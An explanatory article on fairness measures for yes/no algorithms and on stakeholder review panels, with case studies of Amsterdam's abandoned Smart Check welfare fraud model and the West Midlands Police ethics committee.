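# Judging the fairness of AI systems with panels of stakeholders

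## Fairness measures, stakeholders and review panels

A stakeholder panel on AI fairness is a group of people who use an AI system, run it, pay for it or live with its effects, and who judge whether it treats people fairly. Stakeholders have judged systems that pick welfare applications for investigation, help the police, score borrowers, allocate donated food and answer questions in chat. One reason to ask them is that there are several reasonable ways to measure whether a system treats two groups alike, and a system usually cannot satisfy all of them exactly. People have to choose among these measures because there is no formula for deciding which to use.

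*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the problem to the 1960s and 1970s, before its appearance in AI, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and then showed that they could not all be satisfied at once. The problem returned in 2016 in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the program's developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, and an example with invented numbers is the easiest way to show how.

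### Four outcomes and four measures

Suppose a city uses a system to flag welfare applications for investigation. Some applications really do warrant one; call the people who sent them the true cases. The share of true cases in a group is the group's base rate. A yes/no system can then do four things:

- flag a true case (a true positive, TP);
- flag someone who is not a true case (a false positive, FP);
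- pass over a true case (a false negative, FN);
- pass over someone who is not a true case (a true negative, TN).

A fairness measure is a formula that compares these outcomes across groups. Four such measures appear in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of a real system of this kind by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The share flagged is the proportion of a group that the system flags, rightly or wrongly. The false positive rate is the proportion flagged among members of the group who are not true cases. The false positive share is the proportion of the whole group that the system flags wrongly. The false discovery rate is the proportion of flagged people in the group who are not true cases.

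Now take two groups of 100 people each. Group A has 40 true cases. The system catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 10 other people. Group B has 20 true cases. The system catches 15 of them and wrongly flags 5 other people.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 16.7% | 6.25% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 10% | 5% |
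| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 25% | 25% |

The system treats the two groups equally by the measure in the bottom row, since a quarter of flags are wrong in both. But an honest applicant in group A has a 16.7% chance of a pointless investigation, compared with 6.25% in group B. The system catches 75% of the true cases in each group, so laxer detection in group B does not explain the gap.

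Which row matters depends partly on what a flag does to people. If it brings an investigator to the door, the false positive rate is the risk that an honest person runs. The false positive share, which Amsterdam chose for its welfare model, gives the amount of wrongful investigation that a group bears as a whole. The false discovery rate is closer to the investigator's concern, which is whether a flag means the same thing for everyone. (Whether choosing between them is a value judgement, meaning a judgement about what is good or fair as opposed to what is the case, is a question with its own literature.)

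### What the arithmetic rules out

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova worked out why the rows disagree. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that holds for any yes/no prediction in any group. Write p for the base rate, FDR for the false discovery rate and TPR for the share of true cases that the system catches. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1−p) × FDR/(1−FDR) × TPR

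(Her version uses the positive predictive value, which is 1 − FDR, and the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR.) A group of N people with base rate p has pN true cases, and the system catches TPR × pN of them. For each person it flags rightly, it flags FDR/(1−FDR) people wrongly, so a false discovery rate of 25% means one wrong flag for every three right ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1−p)N people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate. This rate is 0.667 × 0.333 × 0.75, or 16.7%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.333 × 0.75, or 6.25%, for group B. The two calculations differ only in the first factor, p/(1−p), which depends only on the base rate.

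When base rates differ, two groups cannot have the same false discovery rate, false positive rate and share of true cases caught, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly or never catches a true case. Neither exception applied to COMPAS. In the data Chouldechova analysed, on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. At any cutoff where the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, their error rates had to differ.

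The city can still make any two of the three quantities match across the groups, but the third will then differ. Suppose it keeps the false discovery rate at 25% in both groups and lowers group A's false positive rate to 6.25%. Because of the identity, the share of true cases caught in group A must then fall from 75% to 28%, so the system finds about 11 of the 40 instead of 30. Chouldechova found much the same with COMPAS, where equalising false positive rates this way would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Alternatively, the city could set the false positive rate at 10% and the catch rate at 75% in both groups. Then 6 of the 36 flags in group A are wrong, and 8 of the 23 in group B, so a flag is much less reliable in group B. Chouldechova leans towards this last option in at least some cases, because the others may reduce the disparity among people who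 do not reoffend while increasing it among those who do, or the reverse.

Despite this result, a single change to a system can reduce bias by all four measures. Lighthouse Reports is therefore wrong to compare the situation to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Suppose the system had started out wrongly flagging 20 people in group A, and better data cut this to 10 with nothing else changed. The gap between the groups would narrow on all four measures, and the gap in the false discovery rate would fall from 15 points to zero. A further cut, from 10 to 5, would narrow the other three gaps again but open an 11-point gap in the false discovery rate. The measures do conflict at that point, but a badly built system may need to improve a great deal before it gets there.

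Exact equality is also more than most people ask for. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed each measure to differ a little between groups and counted the combinations of error rates that still qualified. Over a grid of possible base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. In the invented city, if the system still catches 75% of true cases but wrongly flags only 5 people in group A and 3 in group B, each of the three quantities differs by less than five points between the groups. Yet an honest person in group A is still more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B (8.3% against 3.75%). Somebody also has to choose the tolerance and decide whether to state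 it in percentage points or as a ratio.

Bell and colleagues had mixed results on real data. They could meet all three constraints, however many people they selected, for loan customers in Taiwan, whose default rates differed by three percentage points between the sexes. They found no solution for a Ukrainian school examination with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys. Their program searched with the outcomes already known, so a success shows that a fair selection exists, but someone might not be able to find it in advance. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjust a trained model's outputs to satisfy three conflicting measures as nearly as possible. In their experiments this improved all three measures with little loss of performance.

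A more radical way to avoid the incompatibility is to change the base rates. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who adjust their behavior to the penalties and rewards they expect. An institution that can vary those stakes can, under mild conditions, lead two groups to behave alike, which removes the incompatibility. But the same decision may then need to have harsher consequences for a member of one group than for a member of the other, which many people would call unfair on its face. Penn and Patty acknowledge this trade-off and want it made explicit. They also complain that the statistical measures "do not specify whose errors matter".

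A city cannot certify that a system is fair by checking more measures, because Smola and Smola prove that no finite list is enough. If the two groups' data differ at all, then for any list of measures that a system passes, one can construct another measure that it fails. The theorem counts every difference in averages as a violation, including differences that nobody would mind, so it is better read as a warning about certificates than as proof that every system wrongs someone. Smola and Smola also show that approximate fairness is still achievable.

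These measures depend on knowing who the true cases are. Chouldechova points out that data on reoffending record only the people who get caught, and that US police were clearing 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates are wrong, and so is every measure built on them.

### Who chooses, if nobody arranges it

A stakeholder is anyone who uses, runs, pays for or feels the effects of an AI system. Affected people are the stakeholders the system makes decisions about, or those its output can harm or benefit. In the invented city, the caseworker, the council that pays for the software and the applicant are all stakeholders, but only the applicant risks being investigated.

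If nobody assigns the choice of fairness measure, it tends to fall to the people who write the code. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment*, interviewed 11 practitioners who worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector, mostly for fraud and risk assessment. Policymakers and subject experts took less part than developers and often relied on them to interpret the output. Developers therefore became decision-makers and policy advisers, sometimes without the skills for it. Citizens were absent at every stage. The sample was small and came entirely from inside government, but nobody in it described a meeting at which officials decided that developers should settle questions of fairness; developers did so because nobody else was present.

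### Checking a case and judging a system

Lawmakers who want human judgement in an automated process usually ask for a human in the loop, a person who must judge or approve at some step. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define that person as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They chose this definition because it matches how most regulators think, though they consider it problematic.

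The European Union's AI Act mostly follows the same pattern. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to stop it and to decide, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse its output. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, note that the Act leaves this work to overseers appointed by the organisation using the system, and does not explicitly mention oversight at the level of the organisation. After an amendment in 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

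A caseworker in the invented city checks every application that the system flags and finds that a quarter of the flags in each group are groundless. If she is good at her job, she clears all 15 wrongly flagged people, which matters a great deal to them. But she cannot tell that the system flags honest applicants from group A at a far higher rate than those from group B, because she never sees the honest applicants it did not flag. From flagged files alone, she can estimate the false discovery rate but no other measure of wrongful flags, and she cannot change the system's threshold.

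A reviewer's own habits may be part of the problem. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a workshop where participants examined two real systems, one in health care and one in welfare. They concluded that the designers had built both on the biased intuitions of the people who were now supposed to catch unfairness. This conclusion came from a discussion among experts, not a test, but the mechanism is plausible wherever past human decisions become training data.

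A panel that reviews the system has, or can demand, the full table of results. It can debate the threshold, the choice of measure, the input data, and whether the city should use such a system at all. It cannot help an individual applicant who is wrongly sent a letter, so panel review and human oversight of individual decisions complement each other. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) proposes shifting the emphasis from overseeing individual decisions to reviewing the system. An agency would have to justify an algorithm and win democratic approval for the justification before adopting it.

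### Four kinds of panel

A review panel is a group that judges a system's design or behaviour. It may be a standing committee, which meets regularly and sees many proposals over the years. Its members learn to read technical documents and can remember what a developer promised last time. They also depend on someone for their seats, often the organisation under review. The Responsible AI Institute advises organisations to give community advocates places in such reviews, and to make a project's approval and budget depend on the outcome.

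A council of affected people is made up of people the system makes decisions about, such as welfare recipients. They know what an investigation is like, but may need someone to explain what a false discovery rate is. The wider group they speak for may never have chosen them.

A panel can be a random sample of citizens chosen by lottery, a method usually called sortition. Organisers normally balance the draw so that the panel resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The method's great attraction is that nobody hand-picks the members. Its weakness is that when a system affects only a small share of the population, the panel will include few of those people. If one resident in twenty receives welfare, for example, a panel of 40 will contain about two recipients.

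In a pool of raters, hundreds or thousands of people each judge examples or answer questions alone, often online, and someone adds up the results. Organisers can then compare the judgements of different groups, but the raters cannot change one another's minds. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI Auditing*, name uneven or manipulated feedback as a difficulty for audits that rely on stakeholders, and a large open pool is clearly vulnerable to this. The kinds of panel overlap in practice, since a council of affected people can be a standing body and a pool of raters can be chosen by lottery.

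### Five questions to put to any panel

Two panels with the same name can differ in everything that matters, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Who sat on it? This is partly a question about standing, the entitlement to have one's values counted in a decision. A panel of caseworkers and a panel of applicants might look at the same 16.7% and worry about different things.
2. What were they shown? With only the false discovery rate in front of them, members would see 25% and 25% and go home satisfied.
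3. What were they asked? "Which errors should we equalise?" already assumes that the system will go ahead. "Should we use this?" does not.
4. How did the organisers combine the answers? The rule that turns many judgements into one result is the aggregation. A majority vote can bury a minority of affected people that a requirement of consensus would have protected, and an average can land on a position that no member holds.
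5. What changed? Somebody may have raised the threshold, replaced the measure or dropped the system. It is worth finding out, too, whether they would have done so anyway.

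## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the council that opposed it

Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) was an algorithm that the city of Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. The city followed most of the advice then available on building AI responsibly. It used a model whose workings people could understand, justified its choice of fairness measure, corrected the model when an early test went badly, and consulted a council that represented welfare recipients. The council told the city to stop, but the city continued for another 20 months, tested the model on real applicants, and then abandoned it because the city could not rule out discrimination.

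### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends doubtful ones to an enforcement department. Its investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home, sometimes unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, cites Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, as saying that more than half of the department's investigations find no wrongdoing. In such cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

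Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer cases and find errors in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt from overpaid benefits, which they must repay, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million each year.

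Officials also knew that a national algorithm for childcare benefits had contributed to a scandal in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The city's developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and then adds up the contributions. Anyone with access can therefore see why an application received its score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement.

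A flag did not lead straight to a rejection. As the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes the procedure, one enforcement employee first checked whether the application was really worth investigating, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the decision. (The register is a public list of algorithms that Dutch authorities use or have used.)

Lighthouse Reports found several weaknesses in the 3,400 past investigations used to train the model. The model learned to predict the label "investigation-worthy", which recorded a caseworker's judgement, not a finding of fraud. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label subjectively. If caseworkers had been quicker to apply it to foreigners, the model would learn to do the same. More than half of the training cases also carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their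 ordinary work, so the training population was quite unlike the one the model would assess.

### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council (Participatieraad) advised the city on work and welfare. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from interest groups. One of them, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found Women on Welfare in the late 1970s.

*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), published on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the consultation. At the end of 2021 the project team gave the council a detailed presentation on the algorithm's purpose, the data and parameters it used, the analysis of bias, and how it would change the assessment of applications. The team answered questions, and the council deliberated before writing its advice. According to the article, the variables were hard to explain clearly, and the effort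 to do so made the council's advice possible. The council was therefore informed about the algorithm when it objected. But neither this account nor the journalists' mentions anyone asking the council which kind of error mattered most or which fairness measure to use.

Van der Vliet described a simpler question to the journalists: "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and by her account all of them opposed the plan.

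In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, on three grounds:

- **Discriminatory variables.** The model used inputs such as year of birth, and the council thought it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of possible fraud.
- **Personal data.** Processing so much of it to find a small percentage of irregular applications was out of proportion.
- **Transparency and democratic control.** The city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without enough of either.

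In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. That is roughly what one would expect if caseworkers flag about 7% of people and more than half of the investigations find nothing wrong, though an application can be irregular without being fraudulent. At that rate, the algorithm would process the data of about 97 people who had not committed fraud for every three who had. The council judged proportionality by how many people's data the model would process. The city's register entry instead describes Smart Check as more proportionate than the existing method because fewer people would be investigated needlessly.

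The city treated the council's advice as a list of design faults to fix. It reduced the number of variables, removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and continued with the project. The council stopped taking part. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

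Removing age addressed the complaint about year of birth but could not guarantee that the model would treat age groups equally. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which the City of Amsterdam published for its developers two months after the council's advice, illustrates why with a school that drops nationality from its admissions model. The school still admits hardly any foreign applicants, because postcode is closely related to nationality. The handbook also recommends that developers meet a representative sample of the people a model may affect, to discuss what fairness means to them and how each type of error could hurt them.

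### Two answers about who was worse off

In May 2022 the city's analysts got their first real results. They ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and human experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The council had given its advice two months earlier, so it cannot have seen these results, whatever analysis of bias it saw in 2021.

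Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's results from the city, group by group, and calculated the four fairness measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

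The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures. But its false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that its flags were more likely to be mistaken for them. An official who wanted to defend the model could have quoted only that last row and accurately said that its flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants.

The figures are consistent with one another. The share flagged times the false discovery rate should equal the false positive share, and it does, to within rounding. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group who were not true cases, which puts the base rates at about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. It follows that the model caught about 59% of the true cases among non-Dutch applicants and 44% among Dutch applicants. Chouldechova's identity then gives the false positive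 rates:

- non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 43.9%
- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 25.9%

This cannot count as independent confirmation, since the base rates and catch rates come from the same four figures. But the identity can be used to break the gap into its parts. An honest non-Dutch applicant was about 1.7 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest Dutch one. The difference in base rates multiplies the risk by 1.67. The model's higher catch rate among non-Dutch applicants multiplies it by a further 1.33, and because flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct, it is then multiplied by 0.76. In the previous section's invented city, the system caught the same share of true cases in both groups. Amsterdam's model was laxer with Dutch applicants, so some of the gap did not come from base rates.

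The largest factor, the difference in base rates, is also the least trustworthy because it depends on caseworkers' labels. If caseworkers were too quick to label foreigners' applications as worth investigating, the true base rates were closer together than 60% and 47%, and the city had no good reason to suspect some of the people counted as true positives. Base rates this high also suggest that the figures describe the city's training and test data rather than applicants in general.

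### Why the city chose false positive share

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because groundless investigations harm people, and it thought no group should bear more than its share of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure was about the efficiency of the model's predictions and missed the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The handbook sets out the choice as a series of questions, adapted from a toolkit called Aequitas, from the University of Chicago. A developer first decides whether to compare how often the model selects people or how often it errs, then whether the labels are trustworthy, and then whether the model's interventions punish people or help them. For a punitive system the last question is whom to worry about most. Someone worried about everyone in a group, guilty or not, arrives at the false positive share, and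 other answers lead to the false discovery rate or the false positive rate. The handbook gives no formula for ranking these concerns. (The question about labels is awkward for Smart Check. A developer who does not trust them should leave this branch altogether and ask whether a decision would change if the applicant's age or nationality were different.)

The false positive share also had a practical advantage. According to the handbook, it is useful when developers know little about the people the model does not flag. In the 2022 test, experts re-examined only the applications that the model had flagged. They could count the wrong flags and divide by the number of applicants in the group, but they could not calculate a false positive rate without knowing how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

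The choice disadvantaged honest applicants in the group with the higher base rate. If the developers had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70% without changing the base rates, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have faced a 34% chance of a wrongful flag, against 26% for an honest Dutch applicant. The same proportion of each group would have been wrongly flagged, but a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group was honest. This gap nearly disappears among ordinary applicants. For example, if 3% of one group and 6% of another are true cases, and the model wrongly flags 10% of each group, the false positive rates are 10.3% and 10.6%. Amsterdam's choice was therefore easier to defend for ordinary applicants than for the data the developers used to tune the model.

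### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted during training. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases, they did the opposite.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western files and 40 of 100 Western files are labelled investigation-worthy. Each worthy non-Western file is counted as 0.83 of a case and each of the other non-Western files as 1.25, so both the 60 worthy files and the 40 others count as 50. The Western files get the reverse weights, 1.25 for worthy files and 0.83 for the rest. In the weighted training data, the two groups are therefore equally likely to deserve investigation. Nationality is not an input to the model, but the weighting makes the model less likely to penalise features that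 happen to be common among non-Western applicants.

This made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal on the test data. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city listed Smart Check in the Algorithm Register and claimed there that it treated groups more equally than the existing method on almost all sensitive characteristics.

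Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate had meanwhile grown substantially. The model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants from the start, and reweighting widened that difference. The city later said it had not considered whether applicants had children when it analyzed the model for bias. It had tried to correct only the disparities by nationality, so the model also continued to wrongly flag men at a higher rate.

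Hans de Zwart thought there would always be another problem of this kind. A former director of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, he had advised the city informally on its AI systems for almost two years when he came across the plan in February 2023. In a letter to officials, he argued that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women. If the city corrected that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Smola and Smola's theorem that no finite list of measures can certify a system as fair is a general version of much the same argument. But a city can still reduce the disparities it cares most about, and the existing caseworkers could not have met de Zwart's standard either.

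### Two accounts of the pilot

The city went ahead with a pilot on real applicants in 2023. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only that March, just before the pilot started. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the city council rather than asking it to decide.

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in a 2023 pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam dates the pilot from April to August, the Algorithm Register from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August.

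Openresearch.amsterdam and Lighthouse Reports disagree more seriously about the results. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective". In its detailed analysis, the newsroom found that the number of investigations mostly went up and that the chance of finding an application worth investigating barely changed. It also found that the bias had reversed, so that the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

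On performance, the two accounts can hardly both be right about the same comparison. If the city investigates more people and the share of groundless investigations stays the same, the number of groundless investigations must rise. Perhaps the evaluators compared the pilot with a different period or counted false positives in another way. The comparison was difficult in any case if, as Lighthouse Reports says, the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nobody doing the old job alongside it. (The joint investigation says, on the contrary, that a human reviewed each application in parallel.)

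The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrong flags. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The real counts could make the evidence stronger or weaker, but an official could reasonably call a 22% gap in a pilot of this size inconclusive, even though a careful journalist reported it as a reversal. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

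Both accounts also rest on the city's data. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Investigations probably rose because over half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The model therefore scored too many applicants above the 0.56 threshold. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this, but it found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Reweighting for nationality may have overcorrected when the model was used on a different population. But the disparity by sex also reversed, and nobody had reweighted for sex, which suggests that the change of population was at least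 partly responsible. A correction that balances errors in one set of files may not balance them in another.

### The stop and the vote

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended that the municipality and the city council end the use of Smart Check. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned whether AI should be used at all in decisions about people as vulnerable as welfare applicants.

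Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), stopped the project later that month. He had required the city to be certain that it could prevent unintended discrimination, and the city was not certain. A few months later he told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him for it.

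The city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024. The municipality said an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, and it promised a new system (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). In the meantime, the city would consult organisations that represented welfare recipients. Nothing in the decision connects the abolition with Smart Check.

City council members then examined the algorithm more closely than they had before the pilot. The parties GroenLinks and D66 asked for a technical session, held in March 2024, on how the model worked and how to determine bias. On 17 April the city council agreed with the alderman to end the pilot and all further development. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

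### Is it fair, or should it exist?

The pilot was biased against Dutch applicants and women, but this doesn't clearly show that the Participation Council foresaw the unfairness. The Dutch scandals had mainly hurt migrants. Van der Vliet says the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for the council's opposition, but its written advice was only partly about discrimination.

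Two of the council's three objections would have applied even if Smart Check had come out equal on all four measures for every group the city tested. The model would still have processed every applicant's data to find a few irregular applications, and the city would still have built it without a democratic decision. The city had already resolved the third objection, about year of birth, by removing the variable. Even that objection was about which facts the city may hold against a person, which none of the four measures covers. The council was mostly judging whether the city should have such a model at all, which is a question of legitimacy.

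The project team treated the council's objections as a question about fairness, perhaps because it could work on that question. Developers can quickly delete a variable, but they have no authority to decide whether the city should profile welfare applicants. Officials with that authority could have taken the council's other objections further. The council questioned whether the use of data was proportionate, which depended partly on how many needless investigations the model would prevent. Officials could have asked the council what reduction, if any, would justify the intrusion, and then judged the pilot against the answer. They could also have met the demand for democratic control by putting the plan to a city council vote in 2022. The city council did not vote until April 2024, after the alderman had stopped the project.

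Those who reject such models outright also dispute their purpose. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted officials to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust that recipients feel. No adjustment to Smart Check could have met these objections. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for government ministries, takes a position in between. It accepts the profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions, provided that the system avoids protected characteristics such as gender.

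The alderman ended the project over discrimination, so the city never had to say whether it would have accepted a fair version of the model. IJmker regretted this. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what counts as justified profiling, and she worried that her colleagues would now move on without answering them.

### The managers' case

The people who built Smart Check had good arguments, the strongest being that the alternative, leaving the work to caseworkers, was biased too. While developing the model, the city had also tested its existing procedure for bias, which few organisations do before they automate something. It found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that many of de Zwart's objections about layered biases also apply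 to the caseworkers. Stopping the pilot felt to him "a bit like no decision", although in practice it meant going back to the caseworkers.

De Koning saw the project as an experiment that the city was prepared to abandon, and the city did abandon it. He and some of his colleagues did not think the pilot's results were necessarily a reason to scrap the model, and wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine it. Their view was not unreasonable, because a higher threshold would probably have corrected the excess of investigations. A city can also measure a model's errors, adjust it and measure again, which is much harder to do with a department full of people. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefit system, and its members feared another scandal.

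Fear of another scandal was a reasonable ground for caution in 2022. The further year of testing would have used real applicants, and the model's mistakes would have led investigators to search some of their bank statements. The managers' case also depended on the model being better than the caseworkers, and by Lighthouse Reports' figures it was not. But the managers were right that following the council's advice exactly would have left the existing bias in place. When the journalists raised this with van der Vliet, she agreed that the old system discriminated and said that the council had always said so. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but it had postponed the report several times by the time the journalists published in June 2025.

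## The West Midlands Police ethics committee

Amsterdam's Participation Council judged one algorithm and stopped taking part when the city went ahead with it. In England's West Midlands, the region around Birmingham, a standing committee has been reviewing police algorithms since 2019, some of them several times. Most of its members are experts, and the police have sometimes dropped a project after the committee objected.

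West Midlands Police created a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build tools for forecasting crime and analysing police records. In 2019 the region's police and crime commissioner (PCC), an elected official who holds the chief constable to account, set up the committee with the force. The committee gives the commissioner and the force independent advice on ethical issues arising from the lab's work, as set out in *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (West Midlands PCC, 2019). Its members are volunteers with backgrounds in data science, law, human rights, ethics and social exclusion, and a few local residents. Senior people from the force and the commissioner's office also sit on it. Marion Oswald, a professor at Northumbria University, has chaired it from the start.

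The membership has been fairly stable. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024) lists eight members from outside the force and the commissioner's office, five of whom also appear in West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Notes of meeting held Wednesday 03 April 2019* (2019). Police staff change jobs much faster, often after about two years according to one member, so committee members sometimes remember a project's history better than the officers presenting it.

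Most of the evidence about the committee comes from its own members. *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) reviewed the 18 projects the committee considered between April 2019 and September 2020. Thirteen came from the lab, four from a national police project and one from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Oswald acknowledged that critics could think her too close to the committee to judge it. To keep some distance, she drew her themes only from the published minutes and submitted the paper to anonymous peer review.

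She also led a larger study, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024). The team interviewed 26 people: ten from the committee, six from the lab and the police, and ten community representatives. They also looked at two of the lab's tools. Claire Paterson-Young is a committee member too. Colleagues with no link to the committee chose which of its members and which lab staff to interview, and analysed those interviews. But one of the two committee members on the team helped with recruitment and data collection, and one did much of the writing. This is a reason to discount the study's praise for the committee somewhat, and its criticisms less.

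### From briefing paper to advice

The committee meets every three months. Beforehand, members receive briefing papers, the last minutes and a tracker listing earlier projects and recommendations. Data scientists from the lab present each proposal, sometimes with the senior officer responsible for it, and answer questions. The members then discuss it without the presenters and choose one of six forms of advice:

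- A: approve the project;
- B: approve it with minor amendments;
- C: approve it with major amendments;
- D: reject it;
- E: ask for more information;
- F: for a policy already in action, continue or change course.

The lab considers the advice and may come back with a revised proposal. The meetings are private, but the commissioner's office publishes the minutes and most of the papers. The chief constable decides what the force will use. The committee has no budget and cannot demand information, start an investigation or require anyone to follow its advice.

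West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020) records an example from spring 2020. The National Data Analytics Solution, a project funded by the Home Office to build analytical tools for several police forces, had proposed a tool for finding likely cases of modern slavery in police records. The team said it had "no plans" to share the results with immigration authorities, and one committee member pointed out that this was not a commitment. The team replied that it could give no guarantee. The committee advised approval with minor amendments, and none of those it listed mentioned immigration.

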